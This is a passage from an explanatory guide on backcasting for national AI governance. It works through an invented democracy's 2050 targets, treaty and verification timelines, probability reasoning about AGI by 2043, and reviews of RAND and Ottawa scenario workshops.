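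Tool AI is a choice about what kind of AI to build, while d/acc is mostly about who builds it and what for. A country could want both, and Erkers discussed combining them in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Neither term alone describes a target state. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the idea as speeding up technology while favouring whatever helps people defend themselves over whatever helps them do harm. That gives a direction but doesn't define when a government has reached its goal. A target would need something like the invented country's 30-day shutdown drill.

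The description of the d/acc pathway also includes a drawback called "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones remain exposed to grid failures. The invented country's safety condition would have to hold in its poorest district as well as its average one.

The most detailed target so far is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything). All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The project recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, and tries to predict what would happen if governments carried it out, though it doesn't expect them to.

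Anyone setting a target could usefully make the same separation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per American in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Congress could choose to pay a dividend, but a 64-fold increase in two years depends on the forecast of economic growth being right. The invented democracy's income condition has a milder form of the same weakness, because parliament can decide how to share national income but has much less control over how fast it grows.

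### Who decides what is desirable

Most of these published targets were shaped by experts, whose main advantage is knowing which conditions can hold at the same time. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. But knowing which conditions are compatible doesn't settle what a country should want, and a degree in ethics may not either. The philosopher William MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society shared with trillions of AI beings would look like.

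Critics of Plan A question the judgement behind it as well as its forecasts. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* addresses complaints that it's easy to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, that detail creates a false sense of coherence, and that the plan comes from a very homogeneous community. The response agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly. This fairly answers the complaint about accuracy, but a group of like-minded people can also mistake its own preferences for everyone's.

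In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, the United States and China set the limits on AI, and other countries join as observers with almost no vote. In return, they get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The invented democracy, as a smaller country, might accept these terms but would be unlikely to have proposed them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that there is little reason to expect wise decisions from a process that weighs countries by their bargaining power.

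Opening the process to more people helps, but whoever writes the question still influences the answers. The worldbuilding contest had 352 participants, all volunteers, but its rules excluded worlds in which AGI had never arrived. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Nearly all the experts whom Foresight interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. A reader replied that in his own survey on an online forum, only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents. Foresight explained that its experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim stage and might have answered very differently if asked about keeping it forever. Both groups were also small and self-selected, so the comparison is weak evidence about public opinion.

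The invented parliament could ask a citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lot. This avoids relying on volunteers, but a minority that makes up 2% of the population would still have no members in the assembly about 5% of the time. No assembly can include people who haven't been born, and if the voting age is 18, everyone under 41 in 2050 will have been unborn or too young to vote in 2027.

It would be sensible for the assembly to answer the questions about values, such as how much income people would give up to have a choice of suppliers. Experts would then check whether the conditions are measurable and compatible, and parliament would vote on the result. The experts shouldn't be able to remove a condition for being too ambitious without publishing their reasons.

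The planners could also backcast several targets side by side. A RAND workshop, for example, gave its participants two different worlds for 2045. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) calls for detailed scenarios for rival plans, including an indefinite halt to frontier development, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He says his team is especially unsure how the United States should govern itself in such a future, because that is a social and political question outside the team's expertise.

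For the invented democracy, one group might work back from a market with many suppliers and another from a fair international agency. If both find that hospitals must keep staff who can work without AI, parliament can fund the staff before deciding which future is better. The disagreement matters only where the plans differ, for example over whether to spend money on public computing or on winning a seat on the agency's board. But a divided parliament might fund the shared steps and put off that choice until it's too late.

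### Aiming for a stage on the way

Even a target with broad support could entrench the values of the people who set it. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) points out that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving urgent problems one at a time, because a society facing many huge problems at once needs some way to choose between them.

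MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state that he calls viatopia, from which society could reach an excellent future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. He compares a society in this state to a teenager who has no career in mind but gets a good education. Such a society would have wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, a very low risk of catastrophe and other things that are useful whatever it later wants. It would also keep many futures possible and make decisions in ways that favor better arguments.

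*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares the search for a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is harder to reach if it is small, distant or hard to see. If the island is hard to see, it makes sense to improve the ship and its navigation before fixing a course.

As a starting point for a backcast, viatopia is nearly as vague as "AI benefits everyone". Nobody could audit, for example, whether better arguments are winning. MacAskill says his list is provisional, and a government would have to turn each item into something it could check. Two of viatopia's requirements are also in tension: many futures must stay possible, and nobody can easily overturn the institutions protecting them. Those institutions would be built on particular values, and somebody would have to decide when society had reflected enough. Waiting can also close off options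 permanently, as when a patient dies while a country is still considering whether to allow an AI-designed treatment.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a more practical way to keep options open is to make major commitments explicitly temporary. A law might lapse after 20 years unless the legislature renews it. The best historical example it gives is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, so this approach may suit a small democracy wary of signing away its influence.

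The invented country could therefore add a fifth condition to its target, that in 2050 parliament can take back any public power it has given to an AI system or its supplier. Every law granting such a power would expire after ten years unless parliament renewed it. Parliament would still have to renew a law if nobody else could do the work, so auditors would need to choose one of these powers each year and check that officials could exercise it themselves for a month.

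Parliament can apply the same principle to the target by reviewing it in, say, 2035 and 2043. This is the best reply to the objection about entrenched values, because people who were children in 2027 would get a say before the target year. But reviews would also tempt Parliament to lower any threshold the country is about to miss. It could reduce that temptation by publishing the latest figures and the reason for each change before voting on it.

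Having no target wouldn't avoid the problem of values, because markets and foreign governments would then settle much of the outcome, and neither is neutral between values. A short list of minimum conditions also leaves most of life undecided. The invented country's five conditions don't specify what people should believe, whether they should have jobs or how much they should use AI. Someone who thinks AI should make most official decisions and someone who wants it kept out of government could accept all five.

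### Starting from a bad world

People who disagree about the best future often agree about the worst ones, so planners can also work back from a world they want to prevent. They ask what would have to go wrong to produce that world, and which of those failures they could stop.

In the concentrated-narrow world, the hospitals have to pay the 2039 price rise only if they have few other suppliers, their contracts allow the increase, and they have let go of the staff who could work without AI. Removing any one of these conditions would weaken the suppliers' position. The country can't do much about the number of suppliers, but it can negotiate its contracts and keep some of those staff.

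However, several routes may lead to a bad outcome, and one open route is enough, so planners have to find as many routes as they can and block each one.

*How to Make the Future Better* follows this approach for autocracy after AGI. It describes three ways autocracy could spread or become entrenched: a democracy could become autocratic from within, an existing autocracy could use AI to strengthen its control, or autocracies could come to dominate other countries. Its suggested remedies include developing communication tools that are hard to censor and having more democracies make advanced chips. MacAskill wants to prevent any country, even a democracy, from becoming dominant, because a dominant democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need people's labour.

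Some of these remedies could make another route easier. Speeding up AI development in democracies might keep autocracies from dominating, but it could also intensify an arms race, a risk MacAskill acknowledges. For the invented democracy, keeping hospital staff who can work without AI has no such side effect, although their salaries would come from the same budget that pays for its computers and regulator.

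## Working back to what must be true

The invented democracy now has five conditions for 2050, covering control, accountability, income, safety and parliament's ability to take back powers it has given away. Its planners next work back from those conditions to the steps due in 2027.

### Robinson's procedure

Robinson designed his 1990 procedure for national studies of environment and development, but its steps also apply to AI. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) reports that many researchers have since adapted the procedure to their own subjects. The steps below use the invented democracy as an example.

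1. Determine the objectives. The planners want to know which steps towards the 2050 target parliament must fund in 2027.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. The goals are the five conditions, and one constraint might be a ceiling on spending.
3. Describe the present system. The planners record who supplies AI to the country's hospitals, banks and ministries, on what terms, and how many staff could work without it.
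4. Specify the outside variables, which the analysis takes as given. These include the ageing population and the arrival of AGI in 2036.
5. Construct the scenario. The planners describe 2050 and the route to it, and revise both until they are consistent.
6. Analyse the impacts. If the route would bankrupt the health service, the planners go back and change it.

Working backwards is part of the list's fifth step. Wilson and colleagues note that some analysts start from the future, while others plan forward from the present with the end in mind. The second approach is risky for a government, because officials who start from 2027 will tend to list what their ministries already do.

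Kishita and colleagues describe a later version of the method that adds a check after the goals are set. If a goal seems reachable without structural change, ordinary planning is enough. The invented country could probably meet its condition on appeals by passing a law and hiring officials. It can't get six independent AI suppliers without structural change, so that condition needs a backcast.

### A backcast with numbers

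The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, used a version of this procedure to study how the United Kingdom could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) explains that two earlier British studies had described a low-carbon energy system in 2050 but not the whole route to it. The Tyndall team set out to describe that route, and included international aviation and shipping, which the government's target had left out.

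The team started by choosing four levels of energy that the country might use in 2050, between the equivalent of 90 and 330 million tonnes of oil a year. It was then using about 170 million. They divided demand into 15 sectors in a spreadsheet and gave each an average yearly change from 2002 to 2050. Then they chose fuels and technologies to meet the total. Emissions had to fall from 165 million tonnes of carbon to about 65 million, so whenever a mix exceeded that limit, they changed it and tried again.

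The first column below gives the team's four levels, and the other two follow from their totals by simple arithmetic.

| Energy use in 2050 (million tonnes of oil equivalent) | Average yearly change in energy use | Required cut in carbon per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.3% | 26% |
| 130 | −0.6% | 48% |
| 200 | +0.3% | 67% |
| 330 | +1.4% | 80% |

All four futures meet the same target, but they require very different changes to the energy supply. Carbon emissions per unit of energy need to fall by only about a quarter if energy use nearly halves, but by four-fifths if it nearly doubles.

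With the end-points settled, 20 people, mostly from organisations that carried out energy policy, spent a day working backwards from them. They first named "critical factors", meaning the changes in technology, behaviour or infrastructure that each future would need by 2015 and 2030. These included how fast the country demolished its old buildings, for the future with the lowest energy use, and where to put a large number of nuclear power stations, for the one with the highest. They then broke the most important factors into smaller changes before proposing any policies.

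Leaving policies until last keeps open the choice of how to reach the goal, as the target conditions do. For the invented democracy, a critical factor might be that by 2035 every hospital can move its records to a new AI supplier. A law could achieve this, or a rule that hospitals buy only from suppliers that use a common format.

Mander and colleagues admit that the exercise had weaknesses. One day was too short, so the project team wrote many of the pathways itself. Nobody attended all three of the project's workshops, and the participants had no say in the 60% target. The paper is also ambiguous about the baseline, because its summary measures the cut from 1990 while its calculation starts from 2002. Planners need to set the baseline as firmly as the target year.

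The companion paper, *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios--Part II* (Anderson, Mander and colleagues, 2008), concludes that the 60% cut was achievable even with every source of emissions counted. It also warns that the futures with high energy demand would do a lot of damage by broader measures of sustainability. "Achievable" here means that the team found routes that reached the target in its calculations, not that Britain would take one of them.

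### Required steps and alternative steps

A condition is necessary if the target can't hold without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the target on its own. Most steps in a backcast are at best necessary. To replace its AI supplier within 90 days, for example, a hospital needs four things, none of which is enough alone: other suppliers, a contract that lets it leave, records it can move and staff who know how to make the switch.

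Planners can test whether a step is necessary by imagining that the target holds in 2050 even though the step never happened. If they can explain how, the step is optional. A national supercomputer is optional, for example, because hospitals could switch between foreign suppliers without one. To test whether a list of steps is sufficient, planners imagine that every step succeeded but the target was still missed. For instance, the hospitals might have six suppliers that all rent the same company's data centres, so one dispute cuts off all six. The planners would then add a condition about data centres.

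Some steps are alternatives, and any one of them might be enough to produce the outcome. For example, six suppliers could exist in 2050 because new firms won customers, public bodies ran open-weight models, or foreign competition authorities broke up the largest developers.

The distinction has a large effect on the odds. Suppose the three routes to six suppliers have chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, and are independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 66%. Suppose also that suitable contracts, movable records and trained staff have chances of 90%, 90% and 80%. The chance of meeting the whole condition is then 0.66 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. A planner who mistakenly treated all six items as required would multiply all six numbers and get 1.6%. (All of these figures are invented, and the true chance would be lower than 43% if something such as a chip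 shortage could block all three routes at once.)

Drawing the steps as a tree helps avoid the mistake, provided the tree marks whether all the branches at a point are required or just one is enough. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend a similar diagram for mapping routes to human-level AI, a network in which arrows show what leads to what. They report that the organisers of the 2009 workshop on that subject came to see the problem as like climbing a mountain with many paths, where it is hard to tell which is easiest. A single list of milestones doesn't show that there are several possible paths or that the easiest is uncertain.

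### How fast something has to change

Suppose that in 2027 one developer owns 60% of frontier computing, the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. The planners doubt six independent suppliers could survive alongside it for long, so they want its share to fall to 20% by 2050. These percentages alone don't show how hard that would be.

With 60% of computing power, the developer has 1.5 times as much as all its rivals combined (60/40). With 20%, it has a quarter as much (20/80). For the ratio to fall sixfold over 23 years, the rivals' combined computing power must grow about 8% a year relative to the developer's, on average (6^(1/23) ≈ 1.08). If the deadline were 2035, the relative growth would have to be about 25% a year (6^(1/8) ≈ 1.25).

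| Period in which the share falls from 60% to 20% | Years | How much faster rivals must grow each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2050 | 23 | 8% |
| 2035 to 2050 | 15 | 13% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 20% |
| 2027 to 2035 | 8 | 25% |

These percentages compare growth factors. In a year when the developer doubled its computing power, rivals would have to multiply theirs by about 2.16 to stay on the 2050 path, and by 2.5 to stay on the 2035 path.

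The rivals may not have an 8% advantage, or any advantage, because a developer with the best systems can earn more and buy more chips. If the leader's share rose to 70% by 2030 before starting to fall, the rivals would need to outgrow it by about 12% a year for the remaining 20 years. The planners can use the rivals' relative growth rate as an early check. If rivals have grown more slowly than the leader for three years running, the country should stop relying on ordinary competition.

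The developer's share could also fall to 20% at once, rather than at a steady rate, if a court split it into three equal and independent companies with 20% each. But reaching 20% wouldn't be sufficient, because a single rival could own the other 80%. A better condition would be that no developer owns more than 20%, which requires at least five developers.

### The latest date to start

Many steps on the way to 2050 take years and can't overlap. Suppose the planners want a treaty under which states inspect one another's largest AI data centres. Their scenarios have AGI arriving in 2036, so they want the treaty in force by 2035. They assume negotiating it would take five years and ratifying it another three. Governments would then have to sign it by 2032 and start talks by 2027.

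Inspectors would also need a way to verify what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. If developing the technology takes four years, and legislatures want to see it working before they begin to ratify in 2032, the work has to start by 2028. That leaves a year to spare, because the work can run alongside the talks, which have no slack themselves. If development took six years, it would already be too late, because the work would have had to start in 2026.

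Now suppose AGI looks likely to arrive in 2031, so the country needs the treaty by 2030. Talks would have had to begin in 2022 and work on verification in 2023. In 2027 it is too late to follow that schedule, however strongly everyone supports the treaty, so the planners need a different approach.

The result is only as good as the assumed durations, and past treaties give a rough check on them.

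| Treaty | Time to negotiate | Time from agreed text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years (1965–68) | 1 year 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 9 months (1986–87) | 1 year 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years (1980–92) | Over 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 2 years 8 months (1994–96) | Still not in force |
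| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 2 years 8 months (1995–97) | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 4 years (2011–15) | 11 months |

Each of these treaties except the Chemical Weapons Convention took five years or less to negotiate, but half of them took more than three years to bring into force. The planners have therefore probably been more optimistic about ratification than about negotiation.

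The table also makes treaties look easier to negotiate than they are, because it includes only talks that produced a text. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but have never agreed on one. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also had a head start, because countries had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the closest precedent for an AI treaty, because it lets international inspectors into private factories. It took about 17 years from the start of talks to entry into force. At that pace, talks on an AI treaty would have had to start in 2018 for it to be in force by 2035. If talks started in 2027, the treaty would enter into force in 2044.

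Some of the delay comes from rules that negotiators choose. The Kyoto Protocol couldn't take effect until countries responsible for a large share of industrialised countries' emissions had joined, so after the United States declined, the other countries had to wait for Russia. The test-ban treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it, and several haven't. An AI treaty that took effect once any ten states had ratified it would start sooner, though it might not cover the states with the most powerful systems.

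A treaty can exist without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining, so having a treaty in force was not enough to stop the weapons.

If the treaty can't be ready by 2030, governments could follow the example of the trade agreement that 23 countries negotiated in Geneva in about seven months of 1947. Several of them began applying it provisionally in January 1948, and it governed much of world trade for decades without formally entering into force. Provisional inspections of data centres could start by 2030 if talks began in 2028. Even if work on verification technology began in 2027, the technology would arrive a year late, so the first inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as records of chip sales and electricity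 use.

The invented country should also look for decisions that would close off a path without anyone noticing. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, says backcasting can identify near-term decisions about city layouts, taxes and power grids, for example, that keep long-term goals within reach. For a country that rents its AI, the equivalent decisions are how long to make its first contracts and whether to keep hospital staff who can work without the system.

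### Whether the steps fit together and who will take them

A plan can be impossible even when each of its steps is feasible by itself. *Aggregating demand for three fundamental resources to avoid burden shifting* adds up the basic resources needed by businesses', governments' and industry bodies' plans for reaching net-zero emissions, and compares the totals with what is likely to be available worldwide in 2050. Most of the plans require an improbable expansion of those resources by then. A company planning its own share could easily miss this, because it has no reason to count what everyone else is planning to use.

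The invented country's scarce resource might be people who can check an AI system's work. Suppose that by 2035 it needs 3,000 of them: 500 at its regulator, 900 in its appeals offices, and 1,600 in its hospitals and other essential services. If it has 800 in 2027 and gains 150 a year, it will have 2,000 by 2035, which is 1,000 too few.

To close the gap evenly, the country would need to gain 275 specialists a year. But if training takes four years, the first extra graduates arrive in 2031. The country would have 1,400 specialists by then and would need to gain 400 a year from that point. The planners could expand training in 2027, share staff between the three services, or accept a later date for some of the steps. They couldn't have seen this problem by checking each of the five conditions separately.

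Each step also needs someone to take it. A British government worksheet, *Backcasting*, asks groups to mark each event on their timeline as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, and then work out how to deliver the events in the first two categories. On the treaty path, the invented parliament wholly controls its own ratification. It can help pay for verification research, and it can propose talks but can't make anyone attend. It has no control over whether the states with the largest data centres let inspectors in.

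For those events, planners need to name the actor, what it would have to do and why it might agree. "The international community adopts inspections by 2035" doesn't specify who would act. "The two leading AI states accept inspections" does, but planners still have to explain why those states would accept. Each might do so if it feared a secret project by the other more than it valued its own secrecy. If planners can't find a believable reason, the path lacks an actor willing to take that step, even if they improve the treaty's wording.

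The reason may also hold in only some of the four worlds. Kok (2011) describes an exercise that ran backcasts inside four exploratory scenarios, which let participants look for obstacles and opportunities in each. In the invented concentrated-narrow world, a great power controls its own laboratories and has little to gain from inspections. In the dispersed-narrow world, inspectors would have to find 200 operators, including criminal gangs. The treaty path looks weak in both, but keeping hospital staff who can work without AI helps in all four worlds.

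Even when a path is consistent and the actors are willing, events may not follow it. *Decarbonising the UK revisited 2025* (2025) compares the Tyndall Centre's own scenarios, and more than 80 others from 2002 to 2009, with what happened to British energy. It concludes that major shifts can exceed expectations, but also warns against techno-optimism and calls for more attention to reducing demand. A planner who learned only that change can be surprisingly fast might count on a technology that never arrives, while one who learned only to distrust technology might leave out a route that later turns out to be easy.

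### Ten conditions for 2043

One way to estimate how likely a path is to be followed is to give each step a probability and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%. Both authors took AI seriously. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

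"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It counts only systems in large-scale use by 2043, so a brilliant but expensive system wouldn't qualify. The paper then lists ten things that would have to happen and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

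| Condition by 2043 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour's worth of human work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
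| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and the cost condition lowers it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected at most a 100-fold improvement within 15 years. That leaves a 1,000-fold gap, which AI could close only if it needed much less computation than a brain. They were very unsure how much computation AGI would need, so they thought this was possible but not likely.

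"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" concedes that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". Its ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, and that mean would have to be about 79% for the answer to reach 10%. The paper argues that low odds are correct if all the steps really are required and each probability really does assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

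#### Steps that succeed together

The second of those requirements is hard to meet, because one hidden fact can affect many steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of ten steps has a 90% chance in an easy world and a 30% chance in a hard one. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the real chance of completing all ten is about 17%, nearly 30 times higher, because the easy world alone contributes half of 0.9^10.

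Proper conditional estimates would get this right. The first step would have a 60% chance. If it succeeded, the world would more likely be an easy one, so the second step would have a 75% chance, the third 84%, and later steps would rise towards 90%. These estimates are hard to make because people have to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and they can easily keep thinking about the present one.

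Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for correlation between their conditions, in both directions. They assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but would also face a higher risk of war and of heavy regulation. Still, several of their conditions depend on the same unknown, which is how much computation human-level work requires. If it requires little, AI is cheap to run and needs fewer chips. They say manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If we assume AI costs less than $25 an hour, the smaller requirements are more likely, so a reader could reasonably put the probability of the chip condition well above 46%.

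Timing also links the steps. If someone invents the algorithms in 2030, companies have 13 years to build robots and factories, but if someone invents them in 2042, companies have only one. In many of the worlds where the early steps succeed by 2043, they succeed long before then.

#### Routes left out

The list also has to cover every route, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept their steps general. The only technical commitment they acknowledged was that AGI would run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. Two of their other steps look less necessary than that one.

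Learning faster than people may matter less than it seems, because developers can copy a trained system. If one AI took ten years to learn surgery, a million copies could start work the next day. The contest's definition requires quick training, but an economy could change enormously without it. Robots are necessary only if the definition includes physical work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which the invented democracy uses, does not. But dropping the robot condition alone raises the estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so the definition explains little of the gap between this estimate and others.

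The five conditions about derailment deserve the same scrutiny. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of AI chips, as the essay says, but it could also lead governments to spend far more on chip factories at home. A disaster that delays AI by four years prevents the 2043 outcome only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last four years before the deadline.

#### Progress since 2023

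Evidence since 2023 is mostly about the software conditions. The rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research, make further improvements in algorithms more likely. Neither finding is much evidence about robots, wars or the output of chip factories.

The essay invites readers to substitute their own numbers, and the answer depends heavily on which ones they change. A few illustrative changes show this. Raising the algorithm condition to 95% and the learning condition to 80% brings the answer to only 1.3%. Raising the cost condition to 60% as well makes it 4.7%, and also raising robots and chip production to 80% each makes it 11%. Even if every technical condition were certain, the answer would be only 38%, the product of the five derailment conditions. The most optimistic of the contest's judges, at about 45%, therefore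 had to disagree with the essay about war and regulation as well as technology.

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in 2026 gave figures that imply a 20% to 40% chance of AGI by 2043, under the institute's own definition. That definition is easier to meet because it is looser on cost, deployment and physical work. This explains some of the difference, but a gap of 50-fold or more is hard to explain by definitions alone. The 0.4% estimate is probably much too low. The objections do little to weaken the more modest claim that cheap AI doing nearly all work by 2043 is much less likely than impressive AI by then.

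The planners in the invented democracy can use the list without multiplying the probabilities. Their four worlds all have AGI in 2036, but under the list's cost condition, a system could match professionals that year and still be too expensive for a hospital to run. They could add the price of an hour of AI work to each history, since expensive AGI and cheap AGI would lead to different decisions about contracts and staff. Before they put probabilities on their own path to 2050, they should write down at least one alternative to every step marked as required. If they can't think of an alternative to the treaty, that is the step where the plan most needs a fallback.

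## Running an exercise and judging whether it worked

Planners in the invented democracy will probably draw up their worlds, target and path in a workshop rather than at their desks, because they need officials, suppliers and hospital managers to tell them what they don't know and later to act on the result. Two recent workshops on AI offer useful models, although neither provides much evidence that the methods work.

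### A backcast in a day

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to current decisions, brought 12 people together in Washington for seven hours. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the day as a pilot for combining backcasting with history. The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each main party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

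These participants had no shared idea of a good AI future and no time to write one, so the organisers supplied two, both set in 2045. They adapted Rising Choir from a winning entry in a competition held by Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute project, and edited it with help from ChatGPT. In Rising Choir, AI never becomes AGI, but robots do more than 95% of daily tasks and the world economy has grown twentyfold. People decide everything from where to put drinking fountains to the terms of treaties through an open-source AI tool that gathers their opinions and proposes compromises. RAND staff wrote the other world, The Singularis, to be less decentralised. There, AI-enhanced and unenhanced people live in harmony, AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works ten hours a week.

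Two groups each took one world and spent an hour working back from it. They imagined having written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI, to everyone's surprise, had helped humanity flourish. The book had to explain what people did between 2025 and 2030, how later events followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A well-known journalist who covered AI then interviewed someone from each group as if they were the author. Other organisers could copy the interview, because it makes it hard to evade gaps that people easily overlook on a timeline.

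Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three case studies from the 19th and early 20th centuries. One described how industrialisation displaced workers and held down wages, and how political movements responded with very different plans for redistribution. Another covered electricity and other technologies that were slow to raise productivity and set off stock-market bubbles in the meantime. The third covered monopolies and the laws that restrained them, such as the American food and drug act of 1906, which Congress passed when shoppers couldn't tell safe products from adulterated ones. The groups then spent another hour revising their paths, so backcasting took only two of the seven hours.

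### What changed after lunch

In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario. Participants pointed out that TikTok also shapes opinion on a huge scale, but a single company runs it, and they doubted that a decentralised tool could emerge as the scenario described. They also questioned the twentyfold growth, which would require the world economy to grow by about 16% a year for 20 years while the populations of China, South Korea and western Europe shrank.

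The Singularis group also challenged its scenario, but found a path to it. Patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI enhancements as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually give people abilities nobody had before. This raised the questions of who would get the treatments first, since 60% of Americans have a chronic condition, and whether anyone would stop people from using them to become better criminals.

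In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group discussed whether institutions designed in the 20th century could cope with new technology. It cited the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on people who manage complicated shared problems without orders from a state. It also suggested a new route to its scenario: a political or economic shock causes a backlash, and people with new values then use technology to decentralise power. The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed trade unions. The group also worried that governments get most of their technical advice from people who work for large technology companies.

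The day ended with a discussion of near-term policy, in which participants wanted governments to balance innovation against the public good, rethink competition law for AI, and cooperate internationally. These are reasonable subjects for policy, but a minister would still need to know which law to change, by when, and who would object.

### Why the pilot can't show that history helped

Lempert and colleagues thought the case studies had helped the groups move from criticising the scenarios to taking a broader view, but acknowledged that they hadn't formally evaluated this. In the afternoon session, the participants were also attempting the same task for a second time, after listening to the other group and answering a journalist's questions. Any of these differences from the morning could have broadened the discussion.

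The organisers had sent everyone a 30-page version of the case studies beforehand, so participants may have drawn on history in the morning session too. If they did, the difference between the two sessions would understate the effect of history.

The written account may also include ideas that arose after the exercise. It describes participants citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as proof that useful AI can be built cheaply, but DeepSeek became widely known for this only in January 2025. RAND published the proceedings that April, according to *New Report* (Mussio, 2025), a notice by one of the organisers.

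Such events often broaden discussion. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes asking participants to respond to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. People arrived thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy was for. This shift resembles the one in Washington, and could come simply from spending hours on a hard question with interesting people.

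A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the invented democracy asks officials which budget package they prefer before and after an exercise, and support for licensing falls from 60% to 40%. A similar group of officials spends the same time discussing an ordinary briefing, and its support falls from 60% to 45%. The best estimate of the exercise's effect is then 5 percentage points, not 20. (These figures are invented.)

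The planners would also need enough groups. People in a group influence one another, so 12 people in two groups are closer to two observations than to 12. Suppose half the groups study history and half don't. Independent judges then rank all the groups' paths by breadth, without knowing which groups studied history. If history made no difference, the chance that all the history groups would rank above all the others is one in two with one group of each kind, one in six with two, one in 20 with three and one in 70 with four. The planners would therefore need at least three groups of each kind for even a perfect result to be reasonably convincing.

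Lempert and colleagues recommend such comparisons, along with surveys before and after the event. They would also invite a wider range of people, use more detailed scenarios backed by data, and let participants write their own, which might take two days. Participants would probably care more about the result if they wrote the scenarios, but the groups would be harder to compare because each would start from a different future. An organiser could use the same scenarios for every group when testing the method, and let participants write their own when making a real decision.

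### Looking for neglected dangers in Ottawa

RAND's organisers deliberately set aside the existential risks of AGI, but a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 focused on threats to national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, invited about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The participants met for a day under a rule that nobody could reveal who had said what.

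As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the organisers combined three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Its progress had five possible values, from a stall to superintelligence. People could either control it reliably or not, and the number of leading developers could be large, about two, or one. This gave 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations, of which they chose five:

- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves but becomes more reliable, and almost everyone uses it.
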